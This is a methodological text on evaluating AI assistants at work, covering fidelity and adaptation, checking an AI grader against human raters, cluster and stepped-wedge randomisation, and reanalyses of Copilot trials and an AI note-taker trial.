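A rejected image meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and resented referrals they thought unnecessary.

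The software had high delivery fidelity because it rejected the images it was built to reject, but the protocol required patients to travel whenever an image was rejected. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. A better accuracy score would not have exposed the problem. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme.

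### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

The Thai team improved its programme by departing from the original plan, which raises the question of how much departure an evaluator should allow. Supporters of strict fidelity cite evidence that programmes work less well when staff deliver them loosely. Carroll and colleagues describe a parenting course that clearly improved parents' behaviour when staff delivered it faithfully but had much less effect when they did not. Supporters of adaptation reply that successful programmes fit local needs. Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, find support for both positions, because changes that suit a programme to its users can improve engagement and results, while changes that remove key elements can weaken the programme.

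The usual compromise is to fix the functions and let the forms vary. A function is what a part of the programme must achieve, and a form is one way of achieving it. In Thailand, the function was to get people with eye disease to a specialist. Automatic referral after a rejected image was a form, and replacing it served the function better. For a note-taker, the plan might require a clinician to verify every note before it enters the record. One clinic could do this after each visit and another at the end of the morning, as long as checks on a sample of notes show that the delay doesn't let more errors through.

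The compromise depends on knowing which functions are essential, and nobody knows that for a new assistant. Carroll and colleagues advise keeping the whole programme intact until the essential functions are known. That is too strict for an assistant whose vendor may change it every month. It is better to hold constant the few functions that safety or the tool's purpose plainly requires, and to record every other change. These functions also have to be specific enough that a site could fail to carry them out. "Better documentation", for example, is too vague because almost any change would preserve it.

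If a trial lets sites adapt the assistant, it measures the average effect of the adapted versions. An organisation considering the assistant will usually want that estimate, but it can reproduce the conditions only if someone recorded the changes.

### Recording a change with FRAME

FRAME is a scheme for describing changes to a programme under eight headings. Stirman and colleagues call all changes "modifications" and reserve "adaptation" for planned ones. Unplanned changes are just as important to record, and with a new AI assistant they may be more common.

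Consider a note-taker that misses the results of physical examinations because clinicians examine patients in silence. Two clinicians begin to say their findings aloud, such as "abdomen soft, no tenderness", so that the software can capture them. The entry for this invented example might look like this:

| FRAME heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| When and how it happened | Week 3 of the rollout, during ordinary visits |
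| Planned or unplanned | Unplanned; the clinic added it to staff training in week 6 |
| Who decided | Two clinicians, then the clinical lead |
| What changed | The way clinicians conduct the examination; the software stayed the same |
| Level | Two clinicians, then the whole clinic |
| Kind of change | An addition: clinicians speak findings that they used to type |
| Did the core function survive? | Probably, if the function is a complete and accurate note; unknown for patients' comfort |
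| Why | To get complete notes from software that captures only speech |

"Unknown" is a valid entry in FRAME when neither theory nor evidence settles whether a change matters. Here the evaluator can compare notes from before and after week 3 to see whether more of the later notes include the examination. An observer could check whether the spoken findings are true, since a clinician who says "lungs clear" out of habit, without listening to the lungs, will get a note that reads well but is false. The evaluator could also ask patients whether hearing the findings reassured or alarmed them.

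The change may also shift work instead of removing it. If dictation saves 40 seconds of typing but adds 30 seconds to the examination, the clinician saves 10 seconds overall, but a log of time spent on notes would record a saving of 40. The evaluator should also measure the length of the visit.

Comparing clinicians who dictate with those who don't would be less informative, because those who dictate may see more patients who need a physical examination. Stirman and colleagues warn against confusing the effect of a change with the effect of the circumstances that prompted it.

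Completing all eight headings for every small change would be too much work for a busy clinic. Stirman and colleagues accept that routine users can skip headings that do not apply. Staff could use a short form to report what changed, when and why, and the evaluator could complete the other headings for changes that affect a fixed function or spread to other people.

### A practical data plan

No single source covers both kinds of fidelity and the reasons behind them. The amounts below are reasonable starting points for an organisation with several sites.

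| Source | What to collect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every use, the original draft, the edits and the time of signing | Whether the draft was right |
| Sample of outputs | About 200 random drafts, with the signed versions and, where patients consent, the recordings | Anything the microphone missed |
| Observation | Half a day at each site in the first month and again in the third | What people do when nobody is watching, and why |
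| Interviews | 15 to 20 staff, including people who stopped using the assistant, and some patients | How common each problem is |
| AI grader | A score for every output against the list of required content | The grader's own mistakes |

The recordings matter because the edits show only the errors that the clinician caught. A draft signed without changes may have been perfect, or it may have gone unread. If the vendor deletes the audio, an observer can note the main facts during some visits and compare them with the draft.

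If 10% of 200 sampled drafts have a serious omission, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%. This interval is valid only if the drafts are independent, so the evaluator should sample a few drafts from each of many clinicians.

An AI grader can score thousands of outputs, but people must check it first. For ARC, three annotators independently coded 60 sessions and used their disagreements to refine the coding manual. One of them then decided the final labels. The team gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, 24 of the sessions as examples and tested it on the other 36. Cohen's kappa between its labels and the human labels was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

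A colleague who had not helped to create those labels then coded 12 new conversations without seeing the model's answers, and settled doubtful cases with the study's first author. The intraclass correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.82 for structural steps and 0.74 for evidence-based components. Here, this statistic is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations rather than disagreement between raters.

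Twelve conversations are too few to estimate agreement reliably, because the interval around 0.74 runs from 0.34 to 0.91, which includes both poor and excellent agreement. By a standard approximation, 50 conversations would have narrowed it to about 0.58 to 0.84, and 100 to about 0.64 to 0.82. An organisation should plan for at least 50, rated by two people working separately. If the two often disagree, the organisation should rewrite the list of required content before concluding that the grader is at fault.

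Evaluators can also use the audit to correct the grader's totals. Suppose the grader flags omissions in 18% of drafts, and the human ratings show that it catches 80% of real omissions but wrongly flags 10% of complete drafts. The true rate is then about (18 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 11%. The correction fails if the grader makes more mistakes at some sites than at others, for instance where patients' unfamiliar accents make the transcripts worse. The sample that humans rate should therefore include every site and every language in which staff use the assistant.

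## Choosing whom to randomise and limiting contamination

Logs, audits and observation show what staff do with an assistant, but estimating its effect requires a randomised comparison. Researchers can randomise tasks, people, teams or whole sites. Smaller units give a more precise result from the same number of people, but they make contamination more likely. Contamination occurs when the comparison group gets access to the assistant, uses a similar tool or copies habits that others learned from it.

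### Tasks, people, teams and sites

A hospital could switch on an AI note-taker for a random half of each doctor's visits. Every doctor would then be in both groups, so differences between doctors would cancel out. But a doctor who has seen the assistant set out a treatment plan in a certain way may start typing plans the same way, which makes the two kinds of visit more alike. People can also withhold tasks from randomisation, as many of METR's software developers did with work they didn't want to do without AI, so the evaluator should list the tasks before assigning them. This design cannot detect effects on a person as a whole, such as less burnout, because the same doctor works under both conditions.

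Randomising individuals, as the trials at UCLA and in Nairobi did, makes those effects visible. Contamination then occurs when colleagues share logins, templates and tips, and in Nairobi both groups worked in the same clinics. Contamination usually makes the effect look smaller, but other links between colleagues can make it look bigger. If staff with an assistant send fewer emails and colleagues without one have to send more to get an answer, the difference in email time between the groups will overstate the time saved. People assigned to work without the assistant may also become discouraged, or work harder to prove they don't need it.

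Randomising whole teams limits contamination by keeping close colleagues in the same group. It also lets the trial detect gains that depend on everyone having the assistant, such as no longer having to appoint a minute-taker. Contamination can still occur when people change teams or when a manager runs teams in both groups. The trial also misses effects between teams. For example, a sales team might draft contracts faster than an unassisted legal department can check them.

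Assigning whole sites limits most of this contamination, although head office may copy a good idea from one site to another, and some staff work at both. No choice of unit prevents people from using a chatbot on their own phones. Even a trial of whole sites misses effects beyond them, such as patients moving to the clinic with shorter waits. The main drawback of assigning whole sites is that the trial needs many people.

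### What it costs to randomise groups

Suppose that outcomes vary between patients with variance σ², and that the intraclass correlation between patients of the same clinician is ρ. The total for m patients of one clinician has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second part comes from the resemblance between each pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the clinician's average:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

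The first part is what m unrelated patients would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the required sample.

With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78. A trial that randomises 100 clinicians therefore has 9,000 patients, but they provide only about as much information as 9,000 ÷ 2.78 ≈ 3,240 independent patients. The table extends this example to the same clinicians working in teams of five and clinics of ten.

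| Unit randomised | Patients per unit | Design effect | Information in 9,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single visits, one per patient | 1 | 1 | 9,000 |
| 100 clinicians | 90 | 2.78 | about 3,240 |
| 20 teams | 450 | 9.98 | about 900 |
| 10 clinics | 900 | 18.98 | about 470 |

The table uses a correlation of 0.02 throughout. Two patients of the same clinic usually have less in common than two patients of the same doctor, so the last two rows probably exaggerate the loss. But even at 0.005, the ten clinics would provide only as much information as about 1,640 individually randomised patients. With five clinics in each group, one unusual clinic could also distort the result.

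Adding patients per clinician helps much less than adding clinicians. Doubling the patients per clinician to 180 raises the effective sample size from 3,240 to about 3,930, whereas doubling the number of clinicians raises it to about 6,470. However long a clinician stays in the trial, they can contribute no more than the information of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 independent patients.

Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs, so its effect can be compared with the design effect. If the assistant reaches 20% of the comparison group's visits and works equally well there, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of the true effect, and the trial needs 1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many patients. In this example, randomising visits takes fewer patients than randomising clinicians until contamination reaches 40%, because 1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.78. Moving from clinicians to whole clinics would reduce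 the number of patients needed only if contamination exceeded about 62%.

That calculation covers only whether the trial can detect an effect. At 40% contamination, a trial of any size would underestimate the effect by 40%. An organisation that wants to compare the minutes saved with the price of a licence should therefore randomise larger units well before the break-even point.

### Keeping the comparison group separate

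Some contamination is easy to prevent. The organisation can tie each licence to a named account, train only the people who have the assistant and ask them not to pass on prompts or templates until the trial ends. People who share a task, such as a director and the secretary who answers the director's email, should be assigned to the same group. Promising the comparison group a date when they will get the assistant gives them less reason to look for a substitute.

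Evaluators should rarely try to block every other AI tool. If staff can normally use a public chatbot, a comparison group without one does not represent current practice. A trial that leaves such tools available estimates the benefit of adding the new assistant to what staff already use, which is the benefit the organisation would be paying for.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot that randomised individual office workers and left other tools available. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office software that can summarise email, draft text and answer questions about a meeting. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and followed them for up to six months after their firm handed out licences, starting in September 2023.

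At the time, a firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences. Each firm agreed to allocate at least 50 by lottery and to recruit at least two workers for every licence in the draw. The winners chose how much to use Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded when workers in both groups read email, attended meetings and edited documents, and the researchers compared how the two groups' records changed after the lottery. Because every firm had workers in both groups, differences between firms cancelled out.

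The table gives the intention-to-treat effects. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, and the document figures cover only regular Word users.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of the offer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours (−1.66 to −0.92) |
| Email time outside normal hours, per week | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours (−0.41 to −0.19) |
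| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | −0.1 (−0.3 to +0.1) |
| Teams meeting time per week | 5.22 hours | +0.08 hours (−0.01 to +0.17) |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 (−0.02 to +0.08) |
| Time from first edit to completion, all documents | 187 hours | −5 hours (−19 to +9) |
| The same, documents with several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours (−73 to −10) |

The saving on email was about 15 minutes per working day. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), finds no sign that workers with Copilot neglected their work, since they answered as many conversations as their colleagues. Documents with several authors were finished about 14% (42 hours) sooner, but this is elapsed time, including nights and weekends, rather than time spent working. Meetings took no less time, although people used Copilot most in Teams. The confidence interval rules out an average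 saving of more than about a minute a week.

The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether replies got better or worse. The software measured email time from when people opened messages. Workers with Copilot opened about seven fewer messages a week, and if they read a summary in another application instead, the software would not have counted that time as email. Some of the time saved on email may therefore have been spent in other applications. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but left them full control of the results. The firms had volunteered as early adopters and chose which workers took part.

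### The effect among users

The average saving of 1.29 hours includes people who hardly used Copilot. About 10% of the workers with a licence never used it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The effect among users is the effect of the offer divided by the difference in use between the groups, so it depends on who counts as a user.

Dillon and colleagues, in the version published in May 2025, counted workers as users if they used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. The figures imply that about 36% of workers with a licence did so. Dividing 1.29 hours a week by 0.36 gives about 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time they had spent on email.

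The division assumes that a licence has no effect on anyone who was not a regular user. This is plausible for people who never opened Copilot, but much less plausible for someone who used it in 40% of the weeks. Any time that person saved is counted as savings by the regular users. Suppose the 54% of workers who used Copilot less often each saved one hour a week. They would account for 0.54 of the 1.29 hours, leaving 0.75 for the regular users, or 0.75 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.1 hours each instead of 3.6.

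The published estimate of the effect among users has changed with how users are defined. The first version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, which covered 6,000 workers, put it at 3 hours a week. The latest estimate is 2 hours for the 80% of workers with a licence who used Copilot, and covers only the second half of the experiment. That implies 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 hours for each person offered a licence, compared with 1.4 in the first version and 1.3 in the second. Allowing for rounding, these three figures could be the same. The estimated effect of the offer has been fairly stable, while the estimate among users has ranged from 2 to 3.6 hours.

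The broad definition of a user is better because it excludes few people who could have benefited. Evaluators should choose it before the trial and report the effect of the offer alongside the effect on users. Managers who multiply 3.6 hours by the number of licences they plan to buy would expect almost three times the saving that the experiment found.

### Gains that need a whole team

Meetings took as long as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that this was because summaries made meetings more useful, so workers moved more of their work into them, for instance by holding more brainstorming sessions. The added time would then offset the time saved.

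Dillon and colleagues think a lack of coordination is the more likely explanation. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but to shorten a weekly meeting they need everyone else to agree, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Time in recurring meetings did not change, which is evidence against a large shift in what people used meetings for. Workers with a licence arrived late to meetings or left early more often, which a person can decide to do alone, but the increase was only half a percentage point.

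If they are right, individual randomisation could not have revealed the gain, because it left most teams with too few licences to reorganise their work. But the experiment does not show that the gain exists. The researchers split participants by the share of their close colleagues who had Copilot. Email time fell by 1.43 hours in the half with more licensed colleagues and by 1.16 hours in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meeting time did not fall in either half. This is a weak test, because even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average.

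The differences between firms are more suggestive. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while their use of email, meetings and documents before the experiment explained 11.8%. Better training or keener managers might account for the differences between firms, but the experiment did not randomise either.

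An organisation with many teams can look for team gains by randomising twice. It draws lots to decide which teams get no licences, which get enough for half their members and which get enough for everyone. In the half-licensed teams, a second draw decides who gets one. The results then answer two questions that the Copilot experiment could not:

- Do colleagues without the assistant gain or lose? The evaluator compares unlicensed people in half-licensed teams with people in teams that have no licences.
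- Is the assistant worth more when everyone has it? The evaluator compares licensed people in fully licensed teams with licensed people in half-licensed ones.

Both comparisons are between teams, so the design effect applies to them. A company with a dozen teams would learn little this way and would do better to give the assistant to a few whole teams and observe closely what changes.

### The UK government pilots

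From October to December 2024, the UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. That was more than five times the number of workers who won licences in the Microsoft experiment, but the government pilot had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

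The 26 minutes come from a survey near the end of the pilot, in which people picked a range for the time they saved each day. Analysts took the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. Of the 20,000 licence holders, 7,115 replied. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot, but usage data show that about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, so the survey over-represented users. If the people who did not reply saved nothing, the average across all licences would be about 9 minutes. The true average could be well above that, but it cannot be determined from the survey.

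One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also ran its own evaluation, which gives a partial check. The department had 1,000 of the licences (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. It received 300 usable diaries.

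Its analysts then made a sensible correction. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the time spent counted as a loss. This changed several results:

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
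| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

In the cross-government survey, users said Copilot saved them 19 minutes on presentations and 9 on scheduling meetings. The diaries suggest that neither figure is reliable, though only 14 entries concerned scheduling. The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports much faster and better, but were slower and worse at data analysis in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result.

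The department's usage figures also make it hard to apply the 26 minutes to every licence holder. Its dashboard showed an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for a user to save 26 minutes a day. The survey's respondents used Copilot more often, with 39% saying they used it several times a day, so their own estimates may still be honest.

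The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it, so this finding does not show that Copilot doesn't work. The department's account of what colleagues noticed comes from six people without licences. The cross-government survey supports the claim that many users liked Copilot and felt it saved them time, and the diaries give a rough idea of which tasks to test properly. Neither can establish how much time Copilot saved, because nobody measured what similar staff did without it.

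*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and a comparison group of 2,535 without, asking both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks. Licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. Before any adjustment, licensed staff reported spending 10 minutes less a day on these tasks. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health barely changed this, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated saving from 11 minutes to 19.

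The department argues that staff who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on such tasks anyway, so the lower figure hides part of the benefit. That may be true, but the department acknowledges that the survey measured interest after people had been using Copilot for months. Using it may have made them keener, in which case the adjustment could distort the comparison instead of correcting it.

The 19 minutes are also an average over the eight tasks, whose separate estimates range from 9 to 26 minutes. By these figures, someone who did all eight would save about 155 minutes a day. But when the department asked users directly, only 30% said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The comparison probably reflects differences between the two groups of staff as well as the effect of Copilot.

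A lottery would have avoided this problem. The Department for Business and Trade did give about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, to make its users more representative. If it had also collected data from staff who were eligible for that draw but not chosen, it would have had a randomised trial with about 300 people in the Copilot group. The analysis would have had to exclude the volunteers, who received their licences first. Departments that intended to give everyone Copilot eventually could have drawn lots for the order in which teams received it, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

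## Running a stepped-wedge rollout

In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone starts without the assistant, and groups called waves switch to it in random order until everyone has it. Waves that haven't switched yet serve as a comparison group for those that have. The University of Wisconsin's health system used this design to test its AI note-taker.

### The layout

A Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves. According to Afshar and Baumann, the waves got access to the note-taker in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial. In the table, 0 means a wave does not have access and 1 means it does.

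| | Before the start | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reading down a column compares different people in the same weeks, as in an ordinary randomised trial, while reading along a row compares the same people before and after they got the note-taker. The last two columns contain no zeros, so the trial had a randomised comparison group for only 12 of its 24 weeks. It could not compare clinicians in their fourth month of using the note-taker with clinicians who were still waiting for it.

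The Wisconsin trial followed the same clinicians throughout, a design that *Designing a stepped wedge trial* calls a closed cohort. Other trials randomise sites and measure whoever passes through them. A hospital might switch its wards in random order and record the outcomes of patients admitted before and after each switch, so most patients would experience only one condition. Randomising individuals, as the Wisconsin trial did, is uncommon, according to the review *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*.

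### Why the analysis must allow for calendar time

Most of the zeros in the table are early and most of the ones are late, so anything else that changes over the same months can look like an effect of the assistant.

Suppose the note-taker has no effect, but burnout in the clinics falls for another reason, such as the end of a staff shortage. The average score on a five-point scale is 2.5 before the trial and drops by 0.1 in each six-week period, equally in all three waves. The nine cells marked 1 then average 2.21 and the six marked 0 average 2.43. An analyst who simply compared these averages would conclude that the note-taker reduced burnout by 0.22 points, half the effect the real trial reported. Comparing waves within the same six-week period would correctly show no effect.

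The same problem reversed the direction of the estimated effect in a real trial. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) reanalysed a trial in which ten teams of midwives were trained, in random order, to encourage them to perform membrane sweeps, a procedure that reduces the need to induce labour. Before the training, 44.3% of women had a sweep, compared with 46.4% after it, an odds ratio of 1.11 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.30). But sweeps were also becoming more common in teams still waiting for the training. After adjustment for time, the odds ratio was 0.78 (0.55 to 1.12), which points towards the training reducing sweeps. Both results are compatible with no effect, but the unadjusted one alone could have led a manager to conclude that the training helped.

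Researchers have often neglected this adjustment. Hemming and colleagues reviewed 32 published trials, of which only 17 clearly allowed for time trends in their main estimate. Sample size calculations often omit it too. *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting* (Martin, Taljaard and colleagues, 2016) covered 60 stepped-wedge trials and protocols. Of the 45 that reported a sample size calculation, 15 allowed for time.

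### The Hussey and Hughes model

The usual analysis comes from a 2007 paper by Michael Hussey and James Hughes. For a trial like Wisconsin's, with one score per person in each period, the model is

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + β<sub>j</sub> + θX<sub>ij</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

where Y<sub>ij</sub> is the score of person i in period j. The other terms are:

- μ is the average score in the first period.
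- β<sub>j</sub> is the period effect, the amount by which everyone's score differs in period j from the first period, with or without the assistant.
- X<sub>ij</sub> is the 0 or 1 from the layout table, and θ is the treatment effect, which is what the trial sets out to estimate.
- α<sub>i</sub> is the random intercept, the distance between person i's usual score and the average. The model treats these distances as draws from a bell-shaped distribution.
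- e<sub>ij</sub> is what remains, such as a bad week just before the survey.

A clinician's burnout score might usually be 0.5 points above an average of 2.5. If everyone's score has fallen by 0.2 since the start and the note-taker lowers scores by 0.44, the model predicts 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.44 + 0.5 = 2.36 for that clinician once they have the tool. In a trial that randomises clinics, α<sub>i</sub> is the clinic's usual difference from the average rather than the clinician's, and each clinic contributes many people's scores in each period.

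The model depends on three assumptions. The first is that the period effect is the same for everyone. That is plausible for 66 outpatient clinicians in one health system, but much less so for a company whose waves are its finance, sales and legal departments, because only finance has to close the accounts in January. Hemming and colleagues describe versions of the model in which each group of clusters follows its own trend. These versions make fewer assumptions but usually give wider intervals.

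The model also assumes that the assistant has its full effect as soon as people get it and that this effect stays the same, although people may need weeks to learn a new tool. Finally, it treats any two scores from the same person as equally similar, whether they were taken six or 24 weeks apart.

### The Wisconsin trial

The 66 participants were 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and five nurse practitioners, and nearly half worked in family medicine. They had to see at least 20 patients a week, own an Apple device and be willing to use the tool. The health system paid for the licences, and the vendor, Abridge, did not fund the study.

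The trial's two main outcomes were professional fulfilment and a burnout score combining work exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Both came from the health system's existing well-being survey, the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. Because either result could have counted as a success, the team divided the usual 5% risk of a false positive equally and tested each outcome at 2.5%. Participants completed 99.7% of the surveys.

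Majid Afshar, Mary Ryan Baumann and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The table combines the effects reported in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* with the reanalysis in Afshar and Baumann's slides. The analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, and the times are scaled to an eight-hour working day.

| Outcome | Effect of access (95% interval) | After removing the highest values |
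|---|---|---|
| Burnout (1 to 5, lower is better) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) | Not applicable |
| Professional fulfilment (1 to 5, higher is better) | +0.14 (0.004 to 0.28) | Not applicable |
| Time on notes, hours per day | −0.36 (−0.55 to −0.17) | −0.34 (−0.43 to −0.25), without the top 0.5% |
| Work outside scheduled hours, hours per day | −0.50 (−0.90 to −0.09) | −0.19 (−0.38 to 0.00), without the top 3% |

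The trial's burnout result is clear, but it remains open whether the note-taker made work more fulfilling. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.04 for fulfilment, which is above the threshold of 0.025. The 95% interval excludes zero, but it corresponds to a threshold of 0.05. A 97.5% interval, which matches the 0.025 threshold, would run from about −0.02 to 0.30.

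Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, and this result held when the team removed extreme values. But removing them cut the estimated saving in work outside scheduled hours from 30 minutes to about 11, with an interval that reached zero. Afshar and Baumann trace the extreme values to the scaling, since dividing by a very short working day produces absurd figures. For example, someone with one hour of clinic and 90 minutes of evening work would count as working 12 extra hours. However, removing the top 3% of values may also discard some long evenings that really happened, which the tool is partly meant to shorten. The true saving could lie between the two estimates. An evaluator who plans to scale times this way should decide before the trial how to treat short days.

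UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* said that the technology had cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. That figure matches the trial's fragile result for after-hours work, whereas the reduction in time spent on notes was 22 minutes. In the same announcement, the health system's chief medical information officer called the trial's data "indisputable".

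The median clinician, weighted by number of notes written, used the note-taker for 71% of notes, but the tool produced 38% of the 71,487 notes in the study. The staggered rollout explains part of the gap, because the three waves had access for an average of three-quarters of the 24 weeks. At 71% use in those weeks, the tool would have produced about 53% of all notes. Notes that did not qualify for the tool, or a few clinicians who hardly used it, could account for the rest.

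Consultant360 also lists among its highlights that time fell "without loss of note quality", but the trial did not establish this. The researchers scored 7,966 notes written with the tool, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but they did not score notes written without it on the same scale. Professional coders did compare the two kinds of note on how well they supported the diagnoses used for billing. Notes written with the tool scored 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94, but clinicians had chosen when to use the tool, so this comparison was not randomised.

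The third wave started the trial with lower average fulfilment than the first two waves (3.08, compared with 3.66 and 3.56) and higher burnout (2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33). Based on the published means and standard deviations, differences in fulfilment this large would arise by chance in about one trial in 50. The random intercept accounts for most of any lasting difference between people, but it would not help if people in the third wave rated their work lower because they had just learned they would wait longest. Evaluators can avoid this doubt by running the first survey before they announce the dates.

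Waiting could also have affected people's answers to later surveys. As at UCLA, everyone knew whether they had the tool, and those still waiting may have reported more exhaustion because they were disappointed. The measure of time spent on notes is less prone to this bias because it comes from the record system's logs.

The slides also report that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, while the share with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. These appear to be simple before-and-after figures, which are easier to explain to a board than −0.44 points but include the effects of anything else that changed that winter.

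### Reproducing the power calculation

The team planned for an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.65 between two scores from the same person. Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, give the formula for the variance of the estimated effect under the Hussey and Hughes model:

variance = Iσ²(σ² + Jτ²) ÷ [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + IJU − JW − IV)τ²]

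Baio and colleagues warn that the formula does not suit trials that measure the same people repeatedly within larger clusters. In Wisconsin each person was a separate cluster with one score per period, so it applies. With 22 people in each wave and four periods (before the start and weeks 1 to 18), the inputs are:

- I = 66 people and J = 4 periods.
- τ² = 0.65 is the variance between people and σ² = 0.35 is the variance within a person, so that the total is 1.
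- U = 22 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 132, the number of ones when each person has a row in the layout table.
- W = 22² + 44² + 66² = 6,776, the sum of the squared column totals.
- V = 22 × (3² + 2² + 1²) = 308, the sum of the squared row totals.

The numerator is 66 × 0.35 × 2.95 = 68.1. The denominator is 1,936 × 0.35 + 4,840 × 0.65 = 3,823.6. The variance is therefore 0.0178, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.1335.

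An effect of 0.44 is 3.30 standard errors. A two-sided test at 2.5% requires an estimate of at least 2.24 standard errors, which leaves a margin of 1.05. About 85% of a normal distribution lies below 1.05 standard errors above its mean, so the power is 85%, which matches the slides. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* gives 90%. The same formula gives 91% at the usual 5% threshold, so the paper and the slides probably differ because the team later divided the threshold between two outcomes.

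When all waves are the same size and there is one more period than there are waves, a shorter formula gives the same variance. In the notation used here, the version in *The relative efficiency of staircase and stepped wedge cluster randomised trial designs* becomes

12(1 − r)(1 + Sr) ÷ [n(S² − 1)(2 + Sr)]

for S waves of n people with a correlation of r. Putting in 3, 22 and 0.65 gives 0.0178 again.

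The next table compares this design with parallel trials of the same 66 people, in which half get the note-taker at the start and half do without it until the end. The assumed effect, correlation and threshold are the same for every design.

| Design | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, one survey at the end | 0.246 | 32% |
| Parallel, one survey before and one after | 0.187 | 54% |
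| Parallel, one survey before and three after | 0.144 | 79% |
| Stepped wedge, four surveys | 0.134 | 85% |
| Stepped wedge, five surveys | 0.128 | 88% |

With the same number of surveys, the stepped wedge has an advantage of six percentage points over a parallel trial. The difference between the first and fourth rows is much larger, but most of it comes from surveying people four times instead of once, which a parallel trial can also do. The fifth survey, at the end of week 24, adds little because no comparison group is left by then.

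Leaving out the period effects would give a standard error of 0.079 and an apparent power above 99.9%. Baio and colleagues found the same kind of gross exaggeration in their simulations. A team that plans without period effects will recruit too few people and discover the shortage only when it includes those effects in the analysis.

Power depends heavily on the correlation when the clusters are individuals. It would fall from 85% to 65% if the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.65. Wisconsin's 0.65 came from published test-retest reliability figures, which describe how similar a person's answers are when they take the survey twice. Answers may differ more over six months, so an evaluator should repeat the power calculation with a lower correlation.

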